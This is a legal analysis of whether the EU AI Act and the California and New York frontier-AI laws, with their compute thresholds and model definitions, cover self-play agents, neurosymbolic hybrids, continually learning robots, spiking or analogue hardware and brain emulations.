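A few years ago, the training runs for some self-play systems were among the largest in AI. In a comment on the blog post *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, alexlyzhov (2021) estimated AlphaStar's training compute from the hardware used. DeepMind trained 12 agents for 44 days, each on 32 boards of Google's TPU chips. Assuming the boards ran at a third of their peak speed, that comes to 2.02 × 10^23 FLOP, about the same as AlphaGo Zero. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) cites a finding that GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

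Both DeepMind systems are therefore below the EU's upper-tier threshold by a factor of about 50 and below the American one by a factor of about 500. Sevilla and colleagues expect most of the estimates in their data to be accurate only to within a factor of about two, but an error of that size would still leave both systems well below both thresholds.

Compute is a much poorer guide to generality for self-play agents than for language models. GPT-3 could write essays, translate and answer questions, while AlphaGo Zero could only play Go. Sevilla and colleagues found no consistent compute trend among game-playing systems. Heim and Koessler's case for compute thresholds depends largely on research into pre-training, where more compute reliably improves performance across a wide range of tasks.

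The Commission's counting rules would also make these totals much smaller for the 10^23 test. AlphaStar's 12 agents trained partly by playing against one another. If DeepMind released only one, the updates to that agent would account for at most about a twelfth of the total, or 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP. The compute used to generate the other agents' moves would count, as data generation, only when assessing the upper tier.

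The reduction is even larger for systems that search before they act. AlphaZero ran its network about 800 times to choose each move, while learning from the resulting position once took about as much compute as three runs. Generating a position therefore took more than 250 times as much compute as learning from it once. If the proportions were similar for AlphaGo Zero, its parameter updates would have taken only about 10^21 FLOP.

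A much larger agent with those proportions could be classified inconsistently in the EU. If its total compute were just above 10^25 FLOP, its parameter updates would take only about 4 × 10^22 FLOP. It would exceed the figure for the upper tier but fail both halves of the criterion for being a general-purpose model. The annex makes the problem circular, because the developer has to know whether the model belongs in the upper tier to know which count to use. The Commission could avoid this by relying on Article 3(63), which has no compute figure. If the agent is general and competent enough, it is a general-purpose AI model, and its cumulative compute then puts it in the upper tier.

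### Verdicts

Under the EU AI Act, the simulated agent is a general-purpose AI model presumed to carry systemic risk. The smaller invented agent belongs in the same tier if its abilities are as varied and the Commission counts its self-play as training compute. An agent that can only play games, such as AlphaStar or AlphaGo Zero, is outside the definition at any scale.

The simulated agent is probably a frontier model under California's law, since its experience is for all practical purposes a data set. It is probably also one under New York's law, but this is less certain because courts there have no instruction to read the law liberally. The smaller agent might be a foundation model in either state, but it was trained with far too little compute to be a frontier model.

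## Neurosymbolic systems and what counts as the model

The simulated agent is a single trained network with some software around it, so it is fairly obvious which part is the model. Neurosymbolic systems are harder to classify because their capabilities depend on both learned networks and hand-written logic. A regulator that assesses each network separately may find none general enough to be covered, even if the hybrid is very capable. The hybrid as a whole may well be general, but people wrote much of it by hand instead of training it.

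### How a theorem prover is built

The Harmonic Team's *Aristotle* (2025) describes a hybrid that solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. Aristotle writes its proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Lean includes a checker, a conventional program that accepts a proof only if every step follows logically.

At each step of a proof in Harmonic's system, a language model takes what remains to be proved and suggests a next step as a short piece of Lean code. Lean runs the code and reports what is still unproved. A search algorithm written by programmers then chooses which partial proof to continue, using the same language model's estimates of which are promising. Harmonic started with a pretrained large language model and improved it by reinforcement learning, using proofs the search had found.

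Aristotle has two other main parts. One drafts a proof in ordinary language, splits it into small steps, translates those into Lean and revises the plan when some of them fail. The other handles geometry and is built on Yuclid, a program that applies fixed geometric rules and solves equations. Yuclid has no neural network, but it can solve 17 of the 30 problems in a standard set by itself.

An engineer could reasonably use "the model" to mean the language model alone, the language model with its search algorithm, or the whole Aristotle system. These choices lead to different legal results.

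### The missing European definition

The EU AI Act doesn't define "AI model", and recital 97 (as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu) only distinguishes models from the systems that contain them. This rules out treating a finished product as a model, but it doesn't settle which parts of the product belong to the model.

The European Commission has issued two sets of guidelines that could have settled what counts as the model in a hybrid system, but neither does. The *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) expressly leave the difference between systems and general-purpose models out of scope. In its guidelines on general-purpose models, the Commission says that it understands "model" in "a broad sense" because developers compress, merge and refine their models, which makes it hard to tell when one model becomes another. That helps to follow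 a single model over time, but not to count the models inside a hybrid.

Definitions elsewhere are not much help. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 policy and technical documents, and traced most official definitions back to the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. The OECD's use of "model" has changed. In 2019 it accepted that a model could be based on "data and/or expert knowledge", which would include hand-written rules. By 2024 it described a model as a core component that a system uses to make inferences, with decision trees and neural networks as examples.

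Sun and colleagues propose a narrower definition, under which a model consists of trained parameters and the architecture that uses them. Lean and Yuclid would therefore be outside the model. Several trained parts count as one model if they jointly produce a single inference and can't do so separately. A mixture-of-experts language model, which sends each word fragment through a few of its many sub-networks, would be one model by this test.

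This is a sensible way to divide up a language model, but Sun and colleagues limit it to neural networks and leave neurosymbolic systems for later. They also advise legislators who want to regulate something wider to say so explicitly instead of broadening the meaning of "model". A company selling a hybrid system could cite that advice to the Commission.

### A model that is a system

California's SB 53 and the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) both define an AI model as "an engineered or machine-based system". This is very close to the EU's definition of an AI *system* in Article 3(1). Read literally, it could make all of Aristotle, including the checker and the geometry rules, a single AI model.

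Both states also let a developer publish its transparency report as part of a "system card or model card", which modestly supports this reading. Sun and colleagues note that OpenAI switched from model cards to system cards with GPT-4, and Anthropic with Claude 3.7, as their products came to include more than a model.

Other provisions favour a narrower reading. "Deploy" includes making a frontier model available for "combination with other software", and catastrophic risk excludes harm from such a combination if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Legislators seem to have thought of the model as one component of a larger product. This isn't decisive, because a customer can also combine a complete hybrid with other software. The definition of a model uses the word "system", and a court would need a good reason to read that as "network".

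Neither state requires a frontier model to consist only of weights, though the developer of a hybrid might also rely on the definition of "model weight", which is "a numerical parameter in a frontier model that is adjusted through training". A rule about similar triangles doesn't meet that definition, because it is neither numerical nor adjusted through training. The definition matters mainly for security. Large frontier developers must describe how they protect unreleased weights, and one kind of critical safety incident is unauthorised access to weights that results in death or injury. If a thief used a hybrid's stolen rules to injure someone, that category wouldn't apply, though others might.

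### When separate training runs add up

A developer can merge two networks of the same shape by averaging each pair of corresponding weights, or start training a new network from an old one's weights. In both cases, the European Commission requires the developer to include the compute behind the earlier weights in the cumulative total used for the upper tier. Merging a network trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP and another trained with 5 × 10^24 would therefore produce a model at 1.1 × 10^25, just above the threshold.

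The rule probably doesn't apply to networks that are merely connected. It applies where "a model has been created" from the weights, and in all the Commission's examples the result is a single network. The Commission also refers to "integrating pre-existing model weights", and a determined regulator might say that this covers putting two networks behind one reasoning engine. But if the networks only exchanged messages through a logic engine, each would still have its own weights and its own total below 10^25. The Commission would first have to show that they form one model, which this rule doesn't help it do.

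By contrast, an image network that feeds directly into a language model is part of the same model, so the compute for both should count. The developer usually trains the two together, and neither can answer a question about a photograph alone.

The distinction matters because connected models can outperform a larger single model. Fenwick & West's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, written while California's earlier bill SB 1047 was pending, describes an experiment in which researchers passed answers from one model to another among six openly available language models. The combination beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on a test of chat responses. Each model had used less than 10^26 operations, and the law firm found it unclear how a compute threshold would apply to the group.

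Neither state has a rule on merged weights. If the whole hybrid is the model, the natural measure is the total compute used to train all its parts. The statutes' singular phrase "the original training run" gives developers only a weak objection to this total, because both states have general rules of interpretation under which the singular includes the plural.

### A large language model with symbolic tools

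The most common hybrid is a language model that can call a calculator, a database or a proof checker. If a company trains the language model with 2 × 10^26 operations and sells it with these tools, all three laws apply, because the model meets the definitions without the tools and building it into a product doesn't change that.

This product is also a "general-purpose AI system", which Article 3(66) of the EU AI Act defines separately as an AI system that is based on a general-purpose AI model and can serve a variety of purposes. Recital 100 adds that this capability should come from the model inside the system.

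The result changes if the language model is small. Suppose it was trained with 5 × 10^22 FLOP and only translates users' questions into logical notation, while a powerful engine works out the answers. The language model falls below the Commission's 10^23 figure, and it would probably not meet the statutory definition either, because it is the engine that can perform most of the tasks. Under the American state laws, the system is far below the threshold regardless of what counts as the model.

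### Many small networks and a reasoning engine

A harder case is a system made of 2,000 separately trained networks. One reads pressure gauges, another predicts tides, and another works out how to grip a sack. Training each one took 8 × 10^22 FLOP, so the total is 1.6 × 10^26. A hand-written reasoning engine chooses which networks to run, combines their outputs and makes a plan. The combined system can run a port, a factory or a hospital laundry.

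If a regulator applying EU law examines the networks one at a time, it will find 2,000 narrow models. Each falls below 10^23 FLOP and can't perform a wide range of tasks, so none is a general-purpose AI model. The product then can't be a general-purpose AI system, however versatile it is, because Article 3(66) requires a general-purpose model inside. It is legally just an AI system, and the duties that apply to it would depend on how customers use it.

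The Commission could reply that the networks and the engine together are the model. Recital 97 gives a user interface as an example of what a model needs to become a system, and the combination could exist without an interface. It also maps inputs to outputs, as the OECD expects of a model, and the definition in Article 3(63) concerns what a model can do. This argument is reasonable, but supplying parts together doesn't make them one model, and each network can do its own job without the others. The networks fail the test that Sun and colleagues propose for treating several trained parts as one model.

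The answer could change with the training method. In some neurosymbolic designs, the logic engine passes error signals backwards, so the developer can train all the networks together. The networks come to depend on one another, much like the experts in a mixture-of-experts model. The Commission would have a much better case for treating them as one model and adding up their compute.

A company could also produce the small networks by distillation, training them to imitate a large general model that it does not release. The Commission doesn't require developers to count the parent model's compute toward a distilled model's total. Distillation would not avoid the state laws if the parent was a frontier model, because training the parent would already make the company a frontier developer.

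The states' definitions fit the 2,000 networks better. The whole product is a machine-based system that infers outputs, its combined training data is broad, and its total compute exceeds 10^26 operations. "Trained" can't mean that every part learned from data, because every language model also runs on untrained code, such as the program that splits text into fragments. This answers the developer's best objection, that nobody trained the reasoning engine. It is much less certain that a court would accept the sum of 2,000 independent projects as the training of one model.

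### A mostly hand-built knowledge system

Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat began in 1984, is the best-known attempt to give a computer common sense by writing it down. Its staff entered millions of facts and rules, and an inference engine draws conclusions from them. A company today might build a much larger system of this kind, with one small neural network to interpret camera images.

The California and New York laws would not cover a system whose knowledge was written by people, even if it could do almost anything, because a foundation model must be "trained on a broad data set". The company might use 10^26 operations before release to work out the consequences of the system's rules, but this would adjust no parameters and would be hard to call training.

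The European text is slightly more open, because Article 3(63) mentions training only in an example. If a rule base can be an AI model, as the OECD's 2019 wording would allow, a sufficiently versatile one might qualify as general-purpose. The obligations would still fit awkwardly, since the provider would have to publish a summary of training content when there was hardly any. The Commission also assumes in its annex that essentially all general-purpose models are neural networks, and it would probably treat the small image network as the only model in the product.

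However, the system would most likely be an "AI system". Recital 12 extends that term to "logic- and knowledge-based approaches", which draw conclusions from knowledge that people have encoded. It excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". The exclusion covers a payroll program that applies a tax table, but probably not Cyc, which can reach conclusions that nobody wrote into it.

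The Commission's examples make this line hard to follow. It counts early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI, but later mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining the difference. It also includes search among the relevant techniques, but excludes a traditional chess program that searches through possible moves and scores positions by a fixed formula. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) found the treatment of logic-based approaches unclear. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) objected to another exclusion, arguing that the Act covers logistic regression, a simple statistical method.

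Even a system that counts as an AI system may face little regulation, since the Commission expects the "vast majority" of AI systems to have no duties under the Act. But this is the least urgent of the gaps, because no hand-built system has come close to the versatility of today's language models.

### Whether a capable hybrid will contain a covered model

One could object that these gaps hardly matter because any hybrid capable enough to be dangerous will contain a large language model. Recent mathematical olympiad results support this. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) recounts how neurosymbolic and formal systems produced the first competitive results, with Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 finishing one point short of gold in 2024. A year later, models from Google and OpenAI reached gold working entirely in natural language. A company building a general hybrid today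 would give up a great deal by leaving out a strong language model.

The objection holds when the language model inside is itself general and large enough, not merely because a component uses language-model technology. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof's network, which learned to find proofs in Lean by reinforcement learning. The network has about 3 billion parameters and outputs code, which the Commission counts as text, but it only does mathematics. A version of Gemini translated about a million problems into Lean for training, but a finished prover wouldn't need to contain Gemini. Aristotle is a closer case under EU law because it also reasons in ordinary language, although the Commission could still consider olympiad mathematics narrow.

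Even when the objection holds, the duties may fall on a company that didn't build the hybrid. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that a company that only builds applications on other developers' models is not a frontier developer in New York. In the EU, the developer that supplies the language model is normally its provider, and the company that adds the reasoning engine is responsible for the system. But if the supplier has clearly excluded the EU market, the company that brings the hybrid into the EU becomes the model's provider.

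The language model's compute may also understate what the hybrid can do. A language model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is below the American threshold, even if a reasoning engine lets it match a much larger model. The EU partly addresses this in Annex XIII, which lets the Commission consider the tools a general-purpose model can use when deciding whether to put it in the upper tier. Neither American state law has an equivalent provision, so the hybrid would be covered there only if a court treated the whole system as the model and the other parts had used enough training compute to bring the total up to the threshold.

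### Verdicts

"Arguable" again means that both the regulator and the developer would have a serious case.

| Design | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with symbolic tools, 2 × 10^26 operations | Covered, upper tier presumed | Covered | Covered |
| 2,000 separately trained networks with a reasoning engine, 1.6 × 10^26 in total | Probably outside | Arguable | Arguable |
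| Mostly hand-built knowledge system | Probably outside | Outside | Outside |

The EU covers the 2,000 networks less clearly than the states do, although it covers the simulated agent more clearly. The Act is flexible about how a model works, but it separates models from systems, and the networks are versatile only as a system. The Commission would have a realistic chance of covering them only if the developer had trained them together.

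The argument that the law covers these systems is stronger in California than in New York. New York judges have no instruction to read the law liberally, so they could more easily decide that 2,000 training runs produced 2,000 models, each far too small to be covered.

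## Brain-like systems, continual learning and unconventional hardware

The 2,000 networks in the last example finished training before the company sold them, and they ran on chips whose arithmetic the developer could count. A brain-like system might instead keep learning for as long as people use it, and it might run on hardware that does little or no ordinary arithmetic. Either feature would make a compute threshold hard to apply, however capable the system became.

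### Three kinds of brain-like system

Researchers use "brain-like" for algorithms modelled on the brain, for chips that imitate nerve cells and for copies of actual brains.

Brain-like algorithms can run on ordinary chips. One example is the Thousand Brains Project's Monty, which is still a small research system. *Spike-driven Large Language Model* (2026) presents a language model built on spikes, so a brain-like design can produce language and meet the output half of the Commission's test.

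On a spiking chip, an artificial neuron sends a brief pulse to the neurons connected to it only when it has received enough input. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) describes two of the largest machines. Intel's Hala Point has 1.15 billion neurons, and China's Darwin Monkey has over two billion while drawing only about 2,000 watts. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Engineers have run language models on Intel's spiking chips, but a general system designed for such hardware is still hypothetical. Analogue chips, which compute with electrical currents instead of digital numbers, are at a similar stage. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) also mentions CL1, a commercial product that computes with living neurons.

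A brain emulation would be a simulation copied from a scan of a particular brain. In 2024 scientists published the wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. In a *Nature* paper the same year, Philip Shiu and colleagues used the diagram to simulate the brain and correctly predicted which neurons respond to sugar and start the fly feeding. A human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many neurons, and emulating one remains hypothetical.

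Experts disagree about whether advanced AI will come from any of these approaches. Jeff Hawkins, who founded the Thousand Brains Project, expects machine intelligence to copy principles of the cortex. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects a brain-like algorithm that could need far less compute than today's models, so any compute threshold could miss it. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, explored analogue hardware but came to doubt it because an analogue chip's weights suit only that chip, whereas identical digital copies can learn from different data and pool the results. How the laws count compute also depends heavily on whether copies pool what they learn.

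### When training starts and stops

The European Commission treats a model's lifecycle as starting with "the large pre-training run", the foundational run on a large amount of data that builds the model's general capabilities. Anything the provider later does to the model, even after release, is part of the same lifecycle.

Starting the lifecycle at a pre-training run fits a language model well. A system that learns continually may never have such a run, or the only learning that fits the description may happen over years of use by customers. The lifecycle would then begin after release, when the provider should already have written its documentation. The Commission would do better to start the lifecycle at whatever learning first builds general abilities, whether or not anyone calls it pre-training.

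The end of training matters more, because it decides which operations count towards the upper tier. Compute used after release can probably count. In its passage on cumulative compute, Recital 111 of the EU AI Act mentions only work done "prior to deployment", and a provider could infer that nothing later counts. But the recital says the total *includes* this work, which leaves room for more, and Article 51 refers simply to the computation used for a model's training. The Commission also tells providers whose estimates fall below 10^25 operations to keep monitoring compute "throughout the model's entire lifecycle" and to notify it if they cross that threshold, which would make little sense if the count stopped at release.

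Compute used in the ordinary running of a trained model (inference) doesn't count toward the compute thresholds. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, treat this as a loophole. They estimate that a developer who uses 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute than is optimal can usually cut training compute by a factor of about 100. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that even the most detailed defence of the EU threshold leaves enforcement at the inference stage unresolved.

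In a continual learner, training and inference can be the same operation. The calculation that moves a robot's arm may also supply the signal that changes the network's weights. It should then count as training under the Commission's rule, because it contributes directly to a parameter update. Calculations that leave the network unchanged should not count as training.

California and New York set no cut-off at release. But their rule for counting later training, in AGORA's copy of SB 53 and the New York State Assembly's bill, refers to "material modifications the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Those words don't fit a self-updating system well, since it isn't obvious that the developer is applying anything.

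### Robots that learn from their owners

Some companies already train models on what their customers do. Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer* explains how the company, which makes a coding tool, turns users' interactions into a training signal for its Composer model. Cursor can produce a new checkpoint, a saved version of the weights, every five hours. Because it runs the training loop itself, it should be able to count the computing operations used in this training much as it would before release.

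A hypothetical start-up sells 50,000 robots controlled by a single network, which it trained with only 5 × 10^22 operations. At release, the robots can sweep floors and carry boxes. They send their experience to the company's data centre, where about 2,500 chips update the shared network at a combined 10^18 operations a second, and the robots receive the new weights every night. Two months later, they can also cook, mend bicycles and look after a greenhouse.

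If learning after release counts, the network's total passes 10^23 operations in about 14 hours, 10^25 in under four months and 10^26 in just over three years.

In the EU, the network's first change of status has little to do with those figures. It fails the Commission's output test whatever its compute, so its status changes when it becomes general under Article 3(63). It plainly isn't general at release, but it probably is after two months, and its provider would then have a general-purpose AI model in customers' homes.

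The company could object that it placed the model on the market earlier, when the model was narrow. But Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines placing on the market as first making a general-purpose AI model available, and the company arguably does this on the night it sends out weights that have become general. The Commission's view that a model stays the same model throughout its lifecycle helps the company a little, but it also implies that the provider must keep its documentation up to date as the model changes. When total training compute passes 10^25 floating-point operations, the company should notify the Commission, and the upper-tier duties apply from that moment.

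In California the learning happens in the company's own data centre, so a court should have little trouble finding that the developer applies it. It is less clear how much learning makes a modification "material". Pistillo and Villalobos report that fine-tuning improves a language model by a statistically significant amount, about 2%, once it uses 14.4% of the original training compute. By that measure, the robots' learning would be material within about two hours.

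The company might also argue that the later learning did not modify a foundation model, because a network that could only sweep and carry was not one. The Attorney General's best answer is that the original training run never ended. Fifty thousand households and workshops would supply a broad data set for that run, and the network has proved adaptable.

The start-up could be a frontier developer well before it reaches 10^26 operations. The states' definition covers a person who has started training a frontier model and "intends to use" enough computing power. A business plan in which the network learns at this rate for four years would be good evidence of that intention. A company that only hoped its robots would keep learning would be harder to classify.

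The transparency report is due when a developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, which makes it awkward to time for this network, because it would cross the threshold on an ordinary night three years after release. A court would probably treat the next update as the deployment. It shouldn't treat every update as a deployment, because a company working at Cursor's pace would then owe about 1,750 reports a year. Legislators partly dealt with this by requiring large frontier developers to explain how they decide which modifications are substantial enough to report. In New York, the start-up also couldn't argue that only the model's status on the day of release matters, because the act applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operating in the state, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

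The result changes if the robots learn separately, with each one updating its own copy of the network on its own chip at 2 × 10^13 operations a second. The fleet as a whole does as much learning as before, but a single copy would need about 80 years to reach even 10^23 operations.

Regulators would struggle to add the copies together. The Commission's single lifecycle covers development by the provider or on its behalf, and the Commission suggests that control over the weights may help to show who has modified a model. Once the weights differ from house to house, the modifier could well be the owner. An owner would become a provider only after using a third of the original compute, which would take 26 years. Under the two American state laws, the company could say that its customers' machines, not the company, applied the changes and used the computing power. Neither state law would cover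 a robot that became dangerous in one household, or 50,000 such robots.

*Governance at the Edge of Architecture* (Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal, 2026) proposes a measurement that would help with systems like this. Many spiking chips can flag when a connection changes. A developer could log the share of connections that changed over a given period, and a sudden rise would alert a regulator that a released system was still learning. The measure wouldn't show whether the system had learned anything important, since many of a robot's connections could change while it was adjusting to a new carpet.

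### Counting operations on a spiking chip

Article 3(67) of the EU AI Act defines a floating-point operation as any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers, which are stored with a fixed number of digits and an exponent, like 6.02 × 10^23 in scientific notation. An ordinary artificial neuron multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. One multiplication and one addition together are called a multiply-accumulate, which normally counts as two operations.

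A spike is all or nothing, so a spiking neuron doesn't need to multiply its input by a weight. When a spike arrives, it just adds the connection's weight to a running total. *Neuromorphic Decoding and Dynamical Image Reconstruction* (2026) defines each such addition as a synaptic operation. If no spike arrives, the chip does no computation for that connection.

Spiking chips such as Intel's generally store their weights as integers. A system trained entirely on such a chip would therefore use no floating-point operations, and the EU's presumption at 10^25 floating-point operations, read literally, could never apply to it. A developer could make the same argument after training a conventional language model in integer arithmetic, which is a reason to expect the Commission to resist it. California and New York avoided the problem by counting "integer or floating-point operations". Adding two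 integers is an integer operation, so each synaptic operation on a digital chip should count as one operation in those states.

The Commission's instructions don't settle the point. Developers must count all operations equally, "independently of floating-point precision", which covers long and short floating-point formats but doesn't clearly cover integers. The hardware formula requires a chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, and a spiking chip may have no such figure. The alternative is to count forward and backward passes through the network, but many spiking chips make no backward pass. They learn by local rules, such as strengthening a connection when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one. Developers may choose their own method of estimation, so the Commission could accept a conversion from synaptic operations to FLOP, though it hasn't published one.

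Researchers do have conversions, but they designed them for estimating energy use. *Adaptive Time-step Training for Enhancing Spike-Based Neural Radiance Fields* (2025) uses a common one:

synaptic operations = firing rate × time steps × FLOP

If a tenth of the neurons fire at each of four time steps, the spiking network needs 0.4 synaptic operations for every FLOP in its conventional counterpart. This ratio therefore depends on how often the neurons fire.

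Another method compares energy. *SpikeLogBERT* (2026) calls a direct comparison between the two kinds of network "non-trivial". It assumes that a multiply-accumulate uses 4.6 picojoules and a synaptic operation uses 0.9. A third method compares the number of operations used by whole networks. In *Neuromorphic Decoding and Dynamical Image Reconstruction*, a spiking network that rebuilds images from retinal signals used 5 × 10^9 synaptic operations per sample, while the same architecture in conventional form would need 6.8 × 10^10 multiply-accumulates.

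These methods give very different results when applied to a threshold. The table uses a hypothetical system trained with 2 × 10^25 synaptic operations and counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations.

| Method of conversion | Equivalent in FLOP | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One synaptic operation counts as one FLOP | 2 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Conventional operations that would use the same energy | 8 × 10^24 | No | No |
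| Conventional operations that would do the same work, at the retina network's ratio | 5 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

The last method comes closest to the purpose of a threshold, because it estimates how large a conventional system would have to be to match this one. It is also the easiest to dispute, because the ratio comes from running one small network, while the threshold applies to training a very large one. There is no accepted conversion for training compute. The field has only recently begun to standardise its measurements, through the NeuroBench benchmark. According to *Energy Aware Development of Neuromorphic Implantables* (2025), later work found that NeuroBench's operation counts are not enough even to estimate energy use accurately.

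Kashif and colleagues conclude that compute thresholds are "inapplicable" to brain-like hardware. Their main evidence is that IBM's NorthPole chip was about 73 times more energy-efficient than an Nvidia H100 when running a language model with 3 billion parameters. This is weak support because the test measured a finished model in use, while the thresholds apply to training. The model was also derived from one of IBM's conventional language models, whose training compute IBM could count in the usual way. Researchers still train most large spiking networks on ordinary chips and then move them to special hardware, so the problem is mostly theoretical for now. It would become real if a developer trained a large system on a spiking machine from the start.

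They propose instead that regulators require chip makers to publish the energy used to produce one output on a standard benchmark. This is useful for comparing chips, but a low figure could come from either a weak system or a very efficient one.

The EU has a similar option for its upper tier. Annex XIII, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lets the Commission judge a model's compute from a combination of other variables, such as the estimated cost, time or energy of training. This avoids relying on the definition in Article 3(67), but energy alone would be misleading. At 700 watts a chip, a conventional training run of 10^25 operations uses around 4,900 megawatt-hours. Darwin Monkey could run for a year on about 17.5 megawatt-hours, roughly 1/280 as much.

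Analogue chips are harder still to cover. In a typical design, the input is a voltage and the weight is how easily a component conducts electricity. The current that flows is the product of the two, and currents add up where wires meet. The chip therefore multiplies and adds without representing either number as an integer or a floating-point value. Even the wording in California and New York doesn't cover that, and an instruction to read a law liberally can hardly stretch "integer" to include an electric current. Living neurons raise the same difficulty. The states could count the conventional part of such a system's training, but if there was none, the total would be zero.

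### Whether an emulation is trained

Engineers build a brain emulation mostly from measurements. In the fruit fly simulation, Shiu and colleagues set the strength of each connection based on the number of synapses in the scan and tuned almost nothing else. A company that emulated a human brain this way would have a system that could talk, write software and learn a trade, with hardly any training in the sense used in the laws.

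This would probably keep the emulation outside the state laws, which require a foundation model to be "trained on a broad data set". If the company had to adjust the emulation until its activity matched recordings from the living brain, that would be training, but on a narrow data set about one organ. The Attorney General could reply that the person's lifetime of experience before the scan was a broad data set. But that experience didn't use integer or floating-point operations, so it couldn't count toward the 10^26 threshold.

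The emulation could still cross the threshold later by learning. In their 2008 roadmap for brain emulation, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that simulating a human brain at the level of spiking neurons would take about 10^18 operations a second, the same rate as the robot company's data centre. If all of that counted as training, the emulation would pass 10^25 operations in under four months and 10^26 in just over three years. They estimated 10^22 operations a second for a simulation that also modelled the electrical behaviour of each cell, which on the same assumption would pass 10^26 in less than three hours. But most of these operations would go into ordinary thinking and perception, and only some into changing the connections between neurons. A court would have to decide whether a mind that is always learning a little is always in training, and the states' drafters, who were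 thinking about data centres, gave no guidance on this.

In the EU, the definition of a general-purpose AI model mentions training only as an example, so an emulation could qualify without having been trained. It would be a machine-based system that infers outputs from inputs, and it would be as general as the person it copied. Since it could speak, it would also meet the part of the Commission's criterion that concerns outputs. Other areas of law would determine whether anyone could lawfully sell it.

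### Coverage without a compute figure

The European definition suits a brain-like learner well, despite the trouble with counting. Article 3(63) sets no unit of measurement and no date on which training ends, and a system that could learn a household's chores, a workshop's machines and an office's accounts would meet its conditions more easily than a video generator. The legislators also expected some systems to learn after release, since they defined an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The states' similar definition of an AI model omits those words but does not exclude a system that keeps learning.

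The Commission can also place a model in the upper tier without relying on its FLOP count. The criteria for designation in Annex XIII include autonomy and the ability to learn new tasks, which are the expected strengths of brain-like designs. They also include market reach, and a model is presumed to have a high impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A robot company could reach that number with a network that had used very little countable compute.

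The European definition fits a learning system less well early on, because it wouldn't cover one that could learn anything but had so far learned very little. Such a system would meet the states' adaptability condition sooner, but this is also when it is least likely to have used 10^26 operations. Both approaches could leave a powerful learning system uncovered in its first weeks of public use, when its developer knows least about what it will become.

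### Verdicts

"Arguable" has the same meaning in the table as before. The table assumes that each system can already do a wide range of tasks competently. For the spiking and analogue systems, it also assumes that the developer trained them entirely on spiking or analogue hardware, at a scale comparable to the largest conventional training runs.

| System | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
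|---|---|---|---|
| Robots that share one network | Covered; upper tier probable above 10^25 | Probably covered above 10^26 | Arguable above 10^26 |
| Robots that each learn alone | Arguable | Outside | Outside |
| General system trained on a digital spiking chip | Covered; upper tier by designation | Probably covered above 10^26 synaptic operations | Arguable above 10^26 synaptic operations |
| General system trained on an analogue chip | Covered; upper tier by designation | Probably outside | Outside |
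| Human brain emulation | Probably covered; upper tier by designation | Probably outside | Probably outside |

It is only arguable that EU law covers the robots that learn alone, because the company supplied a narrow model that became general later, in its customers' homes. The Commission would have to show that the company, not the owners, was still developing the model. The case for coverage is weaker in New York than in California where a court would have to stretch "the developer applies" or "data set" to include learning after release, because New York judges have no instruction to read the law liberally.

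## Laws and bills that define covered models differently

Much of the doubt about whether the definitions cover reinforcement-learning agents and brain-like systems comes from a few words that other lawmakers have left out. The simulated agent, for example, learned by trial and reward, has no language, and took 5 × 10^26 operations to train. It is probably a frontier model in California and New York, but only if a court accepts that its experience is a broad data set. That question would not arise under several earlier or foreign laws and bills.

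### Definitions based on size and cost

California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, applied to "covered models". The final text, archived as AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), defined these as AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. A model fine-tuned from a covered model also counted if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The bill set no conditions on data, output or range of tasks. It defined AI as a system whose outputs can influence "physical or virtual environments", wording that California reused in SB 53, so a system that steers a lorry would clearly have counted as AI.

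The agent would have easily met both tests. Its training would cost about $690 million, assuming $2 an hour for a chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second.

The cost test could still have excluded some models later. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the research institute LawAI, points out that the test could only narrow the law, because a model had to pass the compute test as well. In 2024 it had no effect, since 10^26 operations already cost more than $100 million. But computing gets cheaper, and once the hourly price of that chip fell below about $1.44, some models above 10^26 operations would have cost too little to be covered. Below about 29 cents, the agent would have been one of them. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute figure, but the bill fixed the dollar figure and let it rise only with inflation.

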